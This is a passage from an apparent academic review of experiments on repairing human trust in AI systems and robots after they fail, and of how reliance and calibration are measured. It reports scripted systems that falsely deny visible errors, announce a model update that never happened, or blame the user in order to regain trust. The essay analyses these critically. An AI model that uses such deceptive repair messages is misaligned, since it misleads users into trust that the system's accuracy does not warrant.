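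Researchers disagree on what to call these outcomes. For example, a user may start with a wrong answer, get correct advice from an AI and switch to the right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that this would count as appropriate reliance in ten of their 22 studies, as correct AI reliance in another ten, which follow Schemmer and colleagues, and as beneficial over-reliance in the other two, because the technology swayed the user.

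Asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which doing so reduced over-reliance. It is also impractical for large tasks, since a clerk sorting two hundred photographs won't write down her own answer to each. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method for data without first answers, which compares people who saw advice with a control group who saw none. If 50 per cent of the control group answers a case correctly, and 80 per cent of those who saw correct advice do, the advice raised accuracy by 30 of a possible 50 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 60 per cent. The method can measure acceptance across a group, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

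### Sensitivity and response bias

An apology can make a user accept more answers, both right and wrong, without making her better at telling which are right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two changes. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to advice by counting an accepted right answer as a hit and an accepted wrong answer as a false alarm.

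The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Her impressions of right answers and of wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between their centres. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas

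*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means she is reluctant to accept, and a negative *c* means she accepts readily. Before the repair, *H* is 0.6 and *F* is 0.3, so *z*(*H*) is 0.25, *z*(*F*) is −0.52, and *d*′ is 0.78.

| | Before repair | After the apology | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 42 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
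| Agreement, of 100 | 51 | 84 | 72 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 63 | 72 | 84 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.14 | −0.90 | −0.38 |

The apology moved her cut-off a long way but barely changed her sensitivity, while the explanation more than doubled her sensitivity. An explanation can do this only if the AI's errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can pick out random errors, so the best policy in that case is to always follow the AI if it does better than the user on average, and never follow it if it does worse.

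With few trials, a user may reject every wrong answer, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0, for which *z* is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common remedy, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. With only 30 wrong answers per user, the estimate of *d*′ is also rough, so a difference between 0.78 and 0.76 is too small to interpret.

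Accuracy can rise without any gain in sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. People seem to have followed the advice a little more overall, which improves decisions only when the advice is usually right.

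### The same apology from a worse system

If the classifier is right on only 50 of the 100 photographs and the user behaves as before, the apology leads to five fewer correct decisions instead of nine more. Without a repair, she accepts 30 of the 50 right answers and rejects 35 of the 50 wrong ones, making 65 correct decisions. After the apology, she accepts 45 and rejects 15, making 60. Her agreement still rises from 45 to 80, and her sensitivity is still 0.76, because *H* and *F* have not changed.

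The reason is how much evidence she requires before accepting an answer. A second measure of bias, β, is the exponential of *c* × *d*′. It gives how typical a borderline impression is of right answers relative to wrong ones. Her β falls from 1.11 before the repair to 0.50 after the apology, so she now accepts an answer even when her impression of it is twice as typical of wrong answers as of right ones. This is sensible if the classifier is right 70 times in 100, because the odds that an answer is right start at 7 to 3, and halving them leaves 7 to 6. If the classifier is right 50 times in 100, the odds start even and halving them leaves 1 to 2, so she should reject the answer.

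Before the apology, the user trusted the better classifier too little and the worse one about the right amount. The apology corrected her undertrust of the better classifier but made her overtrust the worse one. For the better classifier, no other cut-off would have given her even one more correct decision at the same sensitivity. With these acceptance rates, the apology helps her if the classifier is right more than 57% of the time and harms her if it is right less often, but the apology itself does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

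People are poor at adjusting their judgments to the odds and the stakes without help. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews decades of experiments in which people had to set a cut-off for judging signals, from dental X-rays to military targets. They moved the cut-off in response to the odds and the stakes, but not far enough, a habit that researchers call "sluggish beta".

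Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, even when some do more damage than others. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one. With the better classifier, the user's mistakes then do 73 units of damage before the repair, 112 after the apology and 52 after the explanation, so the apology does harm even though it raised accuracy. Guo and colleagues (2024) used decision theory to build a measure of reliance that accounts for such payoffs. Benk and Sokol object that it assumes someone already knows the payoffs and the best possible choice. The objection is fair, though an experimenter who sets the task can usually supply both.

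### Crossing the repair with the system's reliability

Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether trust changes. To apply it to repair, an experimenter has to vary the message people see after the failure and, independently, how good the system is from then on. The system must improve for some participants, stay the same for others and get worse for the rest, and only some people in each group should see the message.

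The table shows what would happen if the classifier had been right 70 times in 100 and the user's acceptance rates depended only on the message. Each cell gives agreement first, then correct decisions.

| Right answers in 100 after the failure | No message | Apology | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved: 90 | 57 / 61 | 88 / 84 | 84 / 88 |
| Unchanged: 70 | 51 / 63 | 84 / 72 | 72 / 84 |
| Worse: 50 | 45 / 65 | 80 / 60 | 60 / 80 |

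An experimenter who ran only the top row would conclude that the apology is almost as good as the explanation, since it adds 23 correct decisions and the explanation adds 27. Pareek and colleagues were in this position because their simulated AI always recovered. Adding the middle row would not reveal the problem, because the apology still helps there. The apology leaves people worse off only in the bottom row, and how far a system has to decline before it does so depends on how wary people were to begin with.

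The design also shows how closely reliance follows reliability. From the bottom row to the top, agreement rises by 12 points with no message, 8 after the apology and 24 after the explanation. The apology raised reliance in every row and made it depend less on the system's quality. Lee and See would call this weaker dependence poor resolution.

Real participants would not keep the same acceptance rates in every row, because they would see some of the later answers and learn from them. The experiment has to find out how much a message speeds up or slows down this learning. The experimenter therefore needs to measure reliance at least twice after the failure, once straight after the message, before any new answer arrives, and again after a run of new answers. At the first measurement, participants who read the same message cannot know which row they are in. If the experimenter assigned messages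 at random, any rise in trust at that point is not due to the system's reliability. If the message is harmless, people in the bottom row who read it will have lowered their reliance by the second measurement as far as those who saw no message.

Such an experiment can't test whether companies send their messages only when they are true, since the experimenter decides who sees what. It also requires misleading some participants, because a notice of an improved model is false in two of the three rows, while an apology is compatible with all of them. The experimenter has to tell participants about this afterwards.

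Part of the design has a precedent in a 2015 experiment by Pop and colleagues, which Wischnewski and colleagues describe. All the participants ended with a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, but its accuracy had fallen from 100 per cent for one group, risen from 60 for another, and stayed at 80 throughout for a third. In another study that Wischnewski and colleagues review, people judged a system that had dropped from perfect to 80 per cent as less reliable than one that had always been at 80, and they did not give improved systems full credit for improving. So the group with no message may well trust an improved system too little, and a repair message could help there.

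### How researchers measure calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues began with over a thousand papers and kept those that made some comparison between trust and what the system could do. They excluded studies that only compared the trust of people who received an explanation with that of people who did not. Only two of the 96 papers they kept came from medicine, where many researchers had tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

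Even among the papers that qualified, the most common method was weak. Researchers compared average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one, and took higher trust in the more reliable system as a sign of calibration. If people rate their trust in one system 6 out of 7 and in a worse one 5, they have ranked the two correctly but may still trust both too much.

Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. This measure uses more information, but it can also miss that people trust the systems too much. Suppose people expect three systems to be right 95, 85 and 75 times in 100, and the true figures are 80, 60 and 40. The correlation is perfect, but people overestimate every system, the least reliable one by 35 points.

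Eighteen papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The experimenters could work out the ideal number of images to hand over from the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy. In one condition, 18 was too many and 10 too few. This is the only one of the three methods that identifies overtrust and undertrust directly. But people may hand over images to save effort, not because they trust the aid. The method is also easier to apply to systems whose advice people can ignore than to a self-driving car. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid comparing averages where they can, and to decide before collecting data what will count as too much trust.

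None of the 96 papers reported a field study. Three years later, Raees and Papangelis found that experiments were still far from real use. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined, and seven experiments simulated the AI. They want researchers to agree on common measures that separate right advice from wrong, and to check whether a measure gives similar results on easy and hard tasks. They also note that most studies score each interaction separately, so there is little evidence on how reliance develops over time. Studies of repair need that evidence because they have to follow people from a failure through its aftermath.

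All these measures assume a system that gives one answer, which the user accepts or rejects. But a chatbot may offer arguments for both options, and the user may keep one paragraph of its reply and discard the rest. For such cases, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose measuring how much of the system's text remains in the user's final draft and how the user's reliance on it changes from turn to turn. They also suggest planting errors in the replies, recording how often people check them, and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right. If the line is flat, people's reliance does not depend on correctness. Comparing plots from before and after a repair message would show whether the message increased reliance overall or made it depend more on correctness.

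When no answer is clearly right, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. By this measure, someone who relied on the chatbot and didn't get what she wanted relied on it too much. This makes it possible to study reliance on advice about a marriage, but it also counts bad luck as over-reliance. Benk and Sokol's hiker, who followed a correct answer and slipped in the rain, would count as over-reliant, while a hiker who followed a wrong answer and got home dry would not.

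## Experiments that ask people how much they trust a repaired system

In the usual experiment on trust repair, people first work with a system that performs well, or watch it do so, and rate how much they trust it. They rate their trust again after the system fails, and a third time after it apologizes or tries some other repair. The experiment does not test each repair message at different levels of system reliability. How to interpret the third rating depends mainly on whether a comparison group received no message and on how well the system performed afterwards.

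### A drone that missed a bomb

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians first-person videos of two virtual-reality searches of abandoned houses. On each floor, a small drone flew ahead and reported whether it had found any danger. On the first floor, it correctly warned of an obstacle, such as a laser tripwire. On the second, it said the way was clear, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking home-made bomb that failed to explode. Half the participants then heard the drone blame a faulty signal from a camera and add, "I am sorry this put you in danger," while the other half heard nothing. All participants rated their trust in the drone a third time after hearing its advice about the third floor, but before finding out whether that advice was right.

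On a six-point scale, average trust was 4.45 after the first floor, 2.73 after the error and 3.29 at the end. Over the whole experiment, the apology group gave an average rating of 3.71 and the other group 3.26. This difference overstates the apology's effect, because the averages include two ratings made before anyone had heard it, and by chance the apology group already trusted the drone about 0.3 points more at both of those moments. A fairer comparison is the gain after the error, which was 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 without. Both groups had lost about 1.7 points, so the apology group recovered a little under half of its loss and the other group a fifth. Kox and colleagues suggest that the group without an apology may have recovered because nothing else went wrong for a while.

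The drone behaved identically in both groups, and nobody yet knew how its third piece of advice would turn out. The message therefore caused the extra recovery in trust, which did not reflect any difference between the drones. Anyone who took the message literally had a reason to be more careful, since the drone was about to advise on the third floor and nobody had fixed its camera.

The drone's third piece of advice was correct for everyone, but that doesn't show which group's trust better matched its reliability. The drone gave only three pieces of advice in each house, two of them correct, and three is too few to estimate how reliable it was. Participants also only watched, so they never had to decide whether to follow the advice. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that people can base trust on qualities they attribute to a machine rather than on their experience of it, and that such trust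 may be misplaced.

In a repeat of the experiment with 65 Dutch military personnel, trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and then rose to 3.43, and the apology made no detectable difference. Some of the soldiers said afterwards that colleagues do say "I was wrong" but rarely "I am sorry", which may be the reason. However, the researchers analysed the military and civilian samples separately, and failing to detect an effect among 65 people doesn't show that soldiers respond less to apologies than civilians do.

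### How much trust comes back

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot with a screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. In each task it succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the delivery task was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. In the counting task the figures were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8. The students regained 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task.

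Both percentages measure the loss from the peak, just after a success. Before working with the robot, when they had only read a short description of it, the students had rated it 65.3. Compared with that rating, the apology in the delivery task restored trust completely. Neither starting point is the level of trust that was warranted after one success and one failure.

The 14-item questionnaire also mixed questions about the robot's reliability with questions about whether it was friendly and pleasant to interact with. After the apology in the delivery task, ratings for warmth returned to the high 70s, while those for competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The students seem, sensibly, to have judged the robot's manners and its skill somewhat separately, but the single figure of 44 per cent combines the two.

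Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 users of a Chinese survey platform to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. Participants read a conversation in which the doctor's advice contradicted what they already knew, and then a longer version in which it tried to make amends. Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 3.88.

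| | Before the failure | After the failure | Last rating | Share of the loss regained | Did a group hear no message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kox and colleagues, civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% | Yes |
| Kox and colleagues, soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% | Yes |
| Naderi and colleagues, delivery | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% | No |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% | No |
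| Chen and colleagues | 5.35 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 32% | No |

The shares are surprisingly close for systems as different as a drone, a robot dog and a chatbot doctor. But in the last three rows everyone received a message, so those results don't show how much trust would have returned without one. Some probably would have, as it did among the civilians who heard nothing from the drone.

The experiments were also short. Kox and colleagues' videos lasted about five minutes in total. Naderi and colleagues asked about trust again after a brief pause for reflection and found it slightly lower, by 0.4 points in one task and 0.8 in the other.

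When a system has just failed and nobody has fixed it, even a partial recovery of trust may be more than it deserves, though researchers usually treat partial recovery as partial success. Whichever task the students did first, the robot failed, apologized, and then failed the next task, so a student who took the first apology as a sign of improvement was mistaken. No experiment in the table included a comparison of the last trust rating with an independent measure of what the system could do. Pareek and colleagues came closer, because their simulated AI had a known accuracy in each phase.

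### Which message works

Researchers agree much less about what a system should say. *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviews seven experiments in which machines apologized. Apologies repaired trust in three, made no detectable difference in three and reduced trust in one. In that last one, people thought less of the robot's performance after it apologized, but no less of its integrity. An apology may draw attention to the error, a possibility that Kox and colleagues also raise. If so, people who had hardly noticed the error learned about it from the apology, and their lower trust may have been better calibrated.

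Studies disagree about what a system should blame when it apologizes. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had 193 people make 40 investment choices, in five rounds of eight, on the advice of an AI agent whose advice at some point failed them. A human-like agent restored more trust when its apology blamed itself than when it blamed something else, while the reverse was true of a machine-like agent.

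Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI doctor in a plain chat window regained more trust by blaming itself (3.96) than by blaming something else (3.49). With a human-like doctor on the screen, what it blamed made almost no difference (4.01 for itself, 4.06 for something else). They also cite Kim and Song as finding that a human-like agent regains more trust when it blames something else, but Kim and Song reported the opposite.

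The two experiments may not contradict each other, since blaming "something else" can mean different things. Chen and colleagues' doctor blamed the patient for not giving enough information. In Bai and Chen's experiment, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot strayed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors repaired trust most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. *WSM-Aware HRI*, however, cites results in which an apology that accepts the blame worked reliably across several kinds of failure.

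Whether the blame is true matters more for warranted trust. Telling a patient that she left something out is useful if she did, because she can include it next time, but if the system looked up the wrong facts, blaming her is an excuse that teaches her the wrong lesson. Chen and colleagues used both explanations for the same piece of bad advice, so the explanations could differ in how much trust they restored but not in how accurate they were. The most trusted version (4.38) was a human-like doctor that blamed the patient and comforted her with lines such as "I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health." The least trusted version (3.36) also blamed the patient, but through a plain chat window and with factual advice.

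Across all versions, comfort restored slightly more trust than information did (3.98 against 3.77), even though the informative doctor gave a recommended dose and links that a patient could check. The difference is small, and one experiment about fish oil is weak evidence. But Chen and colleagues conclude from results like these that AI doctors need not always take full responsibility and can match their style of support to whichever cause they name. That is poor advice if it means designers may choose which cause the doctor names.

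The kind of failure also matters. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) examined whether it made a difference if a robot framed its broken promise in a competitive game as a failure of competence or of integrity. The distinction affects what a player should expect next, because better software might help a robot that couldn't keep its promise, but one that chose to break it may already have the skill to keep it.

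Esterwood and Robert report that denial did not repair trust in a robot's competence and reduced trust further when its integrity was in question. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, the job candidate did better by denying a breach of integrity. One possible reason is that participants could not know whether the candidate was guilty, while people who have just worked with a robot have often seen what it did.

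### When the system keeps failing

A single failure followed by a single message is an easy test of trust repair, because most machines that fail once will fail again. For *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert also ran a 100-person experiment with repeated errors. In a virtual warehouse, a robot picked ten boxes one at a time, and the participant checked each serial number against a monitor and approved or rejected the box. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. After each error it apologized, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to do better or, in a control group, stayed silent. The denial was "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong", although the participant could see that the numbers didn't match.

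The robot was right on 70 per cent of the boxes in every group. Esterwood and Robert chose that figure because earlier work found that automation improves performance only when it is right more than 67 per cent of the time. The messages' effect depended on how much people already liked the idea of working with robots, especially for promises and especially after the second error. Since the robot was equally accurate for everyone, that difference came from the users.

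The task also gave participants little reason to trust the robot in Lee and See's sense. They could check every box and lost no points for rejecting a wrong one, so someone who distrusted the robot completely could still get a perfect score.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested the same four strategies in a larger experiment, with 240 people whose robot co-worker made three mistakes. This time the researchers asked about the robot's trustworthiness, including its ability and integrity. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), no strategy had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity by the third mistake. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up working about equally well, and denials were consistently the worst.

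This is the main evidence that repair weakens with repetition, which researchers tend to present as a problem for designers to solve. But a user can be right to trust a system less after each error. Suppose the classifier's user takes over the warehouse job. She starts with the same odds that the robot is good or poor as she first gave the classifier, so she expects it to get 84 boxes in 100 right. If she counts every box correctly, she should expect 81 after the first error, 77 after the second and 72 after the third, despite the two correct boxes between errors. The robot's true figure is 70, so a message that restored her expectation to 84 after the third error would leave her overtrusting it.

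So people in this experiment may have been well calibrated when their trust did not fully recover. Full repair means a return to the trust they had before they saw the robot make a mistake, and nothing that happened in the warehouse justified that. People sometimes seem to reason this way. After one failure, 90 per cent of the students in Naderi and colleagues' study would give the robot dog another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63 per cent would. Those who gave up on it pointed to its two errors in two simple tasks. The robot had succeeded half the time at both points, but two failures are stronger evidence against it than one.

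The argument supports the direction of the change in trust, but not its size. Trust ratings can't be converted into a number of correct boxes, so people may have ended up trusting the robot much less than its performance warranted. The errors also came close together, with only two correct boxes between them in the ten-box version, and *When Robots Say No* notes that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

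Trust may fall with every error while the message still raises it as much as before, or the message itself may lose its effect. To tell which is happening, a researcher has to compare trust after each error between the group that heard the message and the group that didn't. If the gap shrinks, the message is losing its effect. That would also be reasonable, since a user who has heard the same apology before two further errors has learned that it doesn't predict better picking.

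In another version of the warehouse task, 400 people first answered questions about whether the robot could have feelings and whether it could act on intentions. The robot again made three errors in ten for everyone who heard a repair message. Apologies and denials restored trust better among people who thought the robot could feel, and among those who attributed a lot of feeling to it, both kept working after repeated errors. Beliefs about whether it could act on intentions made no detectable difference.

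This is the clearest sign of unwarranted trust in these experiments, because a robot's supposed capacity for regret has nothing to do with how often it picks the right box. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so people who thought the robot had feelings may have differed from the others in some other way, such as being fonder of machines, though that fondness is also unrelated to the robot's accuracy.

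### Restoring trust that a system deserves

Defenders of trust repair can reply that they never meant it for robots that perform poorly. In her doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) describes some falls in trust as a logical response to poor performance and necessary for calibration. In her view, repair matters most when people are losing trust in a trustworthy system. Kox and colleagues had argued in the drone paper that people often expect machines to be nearly infallible, so trust falls more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's.

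Suppose a drone has given the right advice on 98 of every 100 floors in extensive tests, and a new user meets one of its rare errors on her second floor. She doesn't know about the tests, so she may well stop listening to the drone. A message that keeps her listening protects her from the dangers the drone would have found, even if only the word "sorry" persuades her. It would be unreasonable to object to the message because it raised her trust.

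To support the reply, an experiment must show that its participants trust the system too little. The experiments on the drone, the robot dog and the AI doctor can't show this, because their systems followed scripts instead of using real abilities and had no test record to compare with the trust ratings. The warehouse robot did have a fixed accuracy, but the questionnaires didn't ask people to estimate it. An experimenter could ask them how many of the next ten boxes they expect the robot to get right, and send the message only to those who answer below seven. Without such a check, we can't tell from the results whether a designer is correcting unfair suspicion of a good system or persuading users to trust a bad one again.

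The drone experiment also tested a way of protecting trust that depends less on expressing regret. In one of the two houses, the drone stated how certain it was of its advice, and it gave the false all-clear on the second floor with 70 per cent certainty. Civilians initially trusted this drone no more than the other one, but after the error they trusted it 0.43 points more. That is reasonable if the percentage is accurate, because a drone that is 70 per cent certain should be wrong on about three such floors in ten, so one error is little evidence against it. Users could also check the percentages over many floors, which they can't do with expressions of regret. In the experiment, though, the percentages were scripted, so participants couldn't find out whether they were accurate.

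## Experiments that compare renewed reliance with known accuracy

Pareek and colleagues set their simulated AI's accuracy in advance. It named pictures correctly 80 per cent of the time at first, then 20 per cent, then 80 per cent again. Just before the last phase, four groups of participants each read a different repair message and a fifth group read no message. The AI then performed identically for everyone.

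### An AI that got worse and then better

Of the 300 participants, 150 judged labels for animals and 150 judged labels for shapes. Each saw ten pictures per phase, five familiar and five unfamiliar. Three seconds after a picture appeared, the AI named it with certainty ("I am certain this animal is a Kakapo"). The participant then marked the label accurate or inaccurate and rated their own confidence. Participants were not told whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, it gave a familiar picture another familiar name and an unfamiliar picture another unfamiliar name. For example, it might call a rectangle a triangle, or an invented "scleratice" a "pyrangle". Participants therefore could not tell from the label alone that the AI had misnamed an unfamiliar picture.

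Participants correctly judged 99.7 per cent of the labels for familiar shapes and 90.4 per cent of those for familiar animals. On the unfamiliar pictures they scored 49.8 and 49.2 per cent, no better than chance.

The paper gives the AI's accuracy in the good phases as 80 per cent, but also describes its "sole mistake" in each as falling on the seventh of the ten pictures, which would make it 90 per cent. The discrepancy is small compared with the fall to 20 per cent.

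ChatGPT drafted the four messages and the researchers edited them. All four open by remarking that the participant seems to mistrust the AI's recent assessments, and all four end with the hope that the participant can trust it again. They differ in between:

- The apology expresses regret for "any mistakes I have made".
- The denial insists that the labels were correct.
- The promise is to do better.
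- The update notice links the AI's performance to its machine learning model and adds that this model "has just been updated".

The denial was false, and participants could see this because the AI had just mislabelled animals they knew. The promise came true. The update notice was literally false, because there was no model to update, but it led people to expect better labels, which they then got.

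### How closely trust followed accuracy

After each phase, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. When accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. These drops are far too large to be chance, but they cover only about 12 per cent of the scale. People also rated the animal classifier at 20 per cent accuracy almost as highly as the shape classifier at 80 per cent, so no one could tell from those two ratings alone that the shape classifier was right four times as often.

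People's use of the labels also followed the AI's accuracy. They were more likely to accept a label for an unfamiliar picture if the AI had just named a familiar one correctly. Pareek and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals, but the regression coefficients printed beside them, −0.472 and −0.576, imply ratios of 1.60 and 1.78. The published figures equal 1 plus the inverse ratios, 0.62 and 0.56, so they are probably a mistake. Correcting them makes the effect larger for animals than for shapes but doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

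An odds ratio of 1.6 is still a modest effect. Someone who accepts half of all labels would accept about 56 in 100 after a correct familiar label and 44 in 100 after a wrong one. If the AI was right equally often on familiar and unfamiliar pictures, this person would make the right decision on only about 52 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Accepting every label would have given 60 right decisions, because the AI was right 18 times in 30 over the whole experiment. Accepting every label in the good phases and rejecting every label in the bad one would have given 80.

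Pareek and colleagues treat the scores near 50 per cent, which are no better than guessing, as confirmation that nobody had expertise in the unfamiliar pictures. The same scores suggest that people adjusted their reliance in the right direction but by too little to improve their decisions. One participant explained that a correct answer on a familiar shape made them "more likely to trust it" for unfamiliar ones.

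### What the messages changed

Trust after the last phase depended a good deal on earlier trust. Among participants who gave the same rating after the bad phase, those who had rated the AI a point higher after the first phase rated it about half a point higher at the end. Pareek and colleagues' statistical model adjusted for earlier trust, and for each person's general inclination to trust automation, before comparing the groups. The comparison therefore avoids the flaw in the drone experiment, where the group that heard an apology had trusted the drone more to begin with.

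The table gives each message's effect on final trust, compared with no message, in points on the seven-point scale. Pareek and colleagues report how much higher final trust was with the update notice than with no message, a promise or a denial, and how much higher it was with an apology than with a denial. The other entries are calculated by subtracting these reported differences.

| Message before the last phase | Shapes | Animals |
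|---|---|---|
| Update notice | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

In both tasks, trust ratings were about 0.7 points higher after the update notice than after silence, a clear difference given standard errors of a little under 0.2. That is as much trust as people had lost when the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Part of the effect may come from a six-second wait after the notice, which the researchers added to make the update seem real and which no other group had.

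Pareek and colleagues also conclude that the update notice raised trust above its starting level. Their graphs show the update group's final trust above the average for all participants after the first phase, but they report no test of that difference, so it is less certain than the update group's lead over participants who received no message. The difference matters for calibration because the AI was no better at the end than at the start, and its record now included failing badly for ten pictures in a row.

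The evidence for the apology is weaker than its second place in the paper's ranking suggests. Pareek and colleagues report only one significant difference for it, its lead over denial. Its lead over silence is 1.7 standard errors for shapes and 1.4 for animals, and neither would be significant after correcting for comparisons among the five groups. Different people did the two tasks, though, so it is fair to average the two leads, which gives 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.13. An apology therefore probably helps a little, and by the same calculation a denial probably hurts about as much as an apology helps. Several participants thought the denial was an attempt to deceive them, and one asked "Who is to blame if not it?!"

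The promise had no measurable effect. This is odd if trust is a prediction of how often the AI will be right, because the promise and the update notice both led people to expect better labels, and both came true. Some participants doubted that an AI's promise would change anything. Pareek and colleagues suggest that people find a technical improvement more predictable than a good intention. They also suggest that the AI seemed less deceptive because the notice gave a faulty model as the cause of the errors. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so the explanations rest on participants' later comments.

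A simpler explanation may be that people know from their phones and computers that updates change how software behaves, and that companies announcing an update have usually made one. They have no such experience with promises from a program. If so, participants gave each message about the weight it would deserve outside the laboratory.

### Which group trusted the AI the right amount

Pareek and colleagues set the AI's accuracy themselves, but they didn't ask people how many right answers they expected from it, so the results don't show which group ended up best calibrated. Even if they had asked, it isn't obvious what the correct forecast would have been.

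The AI was right on 8 of 10 pictures in the first phase, 2 in the second and 8 in the third. Someone forecasting the next ten could reasonably say 8, if she thought the AI was now working properly, or 6, its average across the three phases, if she thought it had good and bad spells that she could not predict. The experiment ended after the third phase, so it did not test either forecast.

The update notice matters for this choice. A participant who believed it had reason to disregard the second phase, since those errors would have come from an old model, and to expect 8. A participant who saw no notice might sensibly expect 6. The two groups could therefore reasonably hold different levels of trust in the same AI, given what they had read. But the update group's higher expectation would have been based on a false notice.

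A simple calculation suggests how much of the difference should have remained after ten more pictures. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is either working, and right 80 per cent of the time, or broken, and right 20 per cent of the time. Without a message, she puts the chance that it works again at 10 per cent, and so expects 26 right answers in 100. Another participant, who has read the update notice, puts the chance at 50 per cent and expects 50 right answers. Both then see the AI name four of the five familiar pictures correctly. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the AI works by four and each wrong one divides them by four, so the odds rise 64-fold. The first participant now expects 73 right answers in 100 and the second expects 79, so the gap between them has shrunk from 24 to 6.

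In the example, the gap between the two people has shrunk from 24 points to 6, about a tenth of the drop in accuracy between the first two phases. In the experiment, the gap in trust after the last phase was as large as the drop in trust between those two phases. There are at least three possible explanations for why participants behaved differently from the people in the example.

Participants who saw no message may have learned slowly from the last phase. One wrote that the AI "has to re-earn my trust", and another wrote that trust was gone after the mistakes on familiar shapes. If most of this group felt the same way, they trusted the recovered system too little, and the update notice corrected this in the people who saw it.

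The ratings may also have measured something other than expected accuracy. Participants filled out the questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which includes items on whether the system is deceptive and has integrity. One participant wrote that the notice removed the suspicion that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. Losing that suspicion would raise a person's score even if they expected the same number of right answers as before.

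The third explanation is that people feared another collapse. The AI had failed once without warning, and ten good pictures don't show that it won't fail again. A second collapse would seem less likely to people who believed that the old model caused the trouble. If this explanation is right, a lasting gap is reasonable, at least for people who had no way of knowing that the notice was untrue.

An experiment with a group whose AI stayed at 20 per cent would help to separate these explanations and show whether the notice does any harm. If the AI got only one of the five familiar pictures right, the person in the example who read the notice would drop from 50 to 21, and the one who read nothing would end at 20, so neither would overtrust it. Real participants might take longer to lose trust, and meanwhile they would be accepting its labels for unfamiliar animals. Some of the comments suggest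 that they would spot the AI's mistakes. One participant trusted the AI again after its apology, then lost that trust when it got a cow wrong.

Pareek and colleagues could have added this condition for only about $1,200 in participant payments. It would have required five more groups of 30 in each task, or 300 more people, and they paid each participant $4.

They recorded whether each person accepted each label, but they report acceptance only for all the groups together. The reported effects of the messages are therefore effects on a questionnaire. The data could show whether people who read the update notice accepted more labels for unfamiliar animals, and whether these were the right ones to accept, but the paper doesn't report this. The 0.7 points may have come with a large change in what people did or with almost none.

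### One wrong answer in twenty

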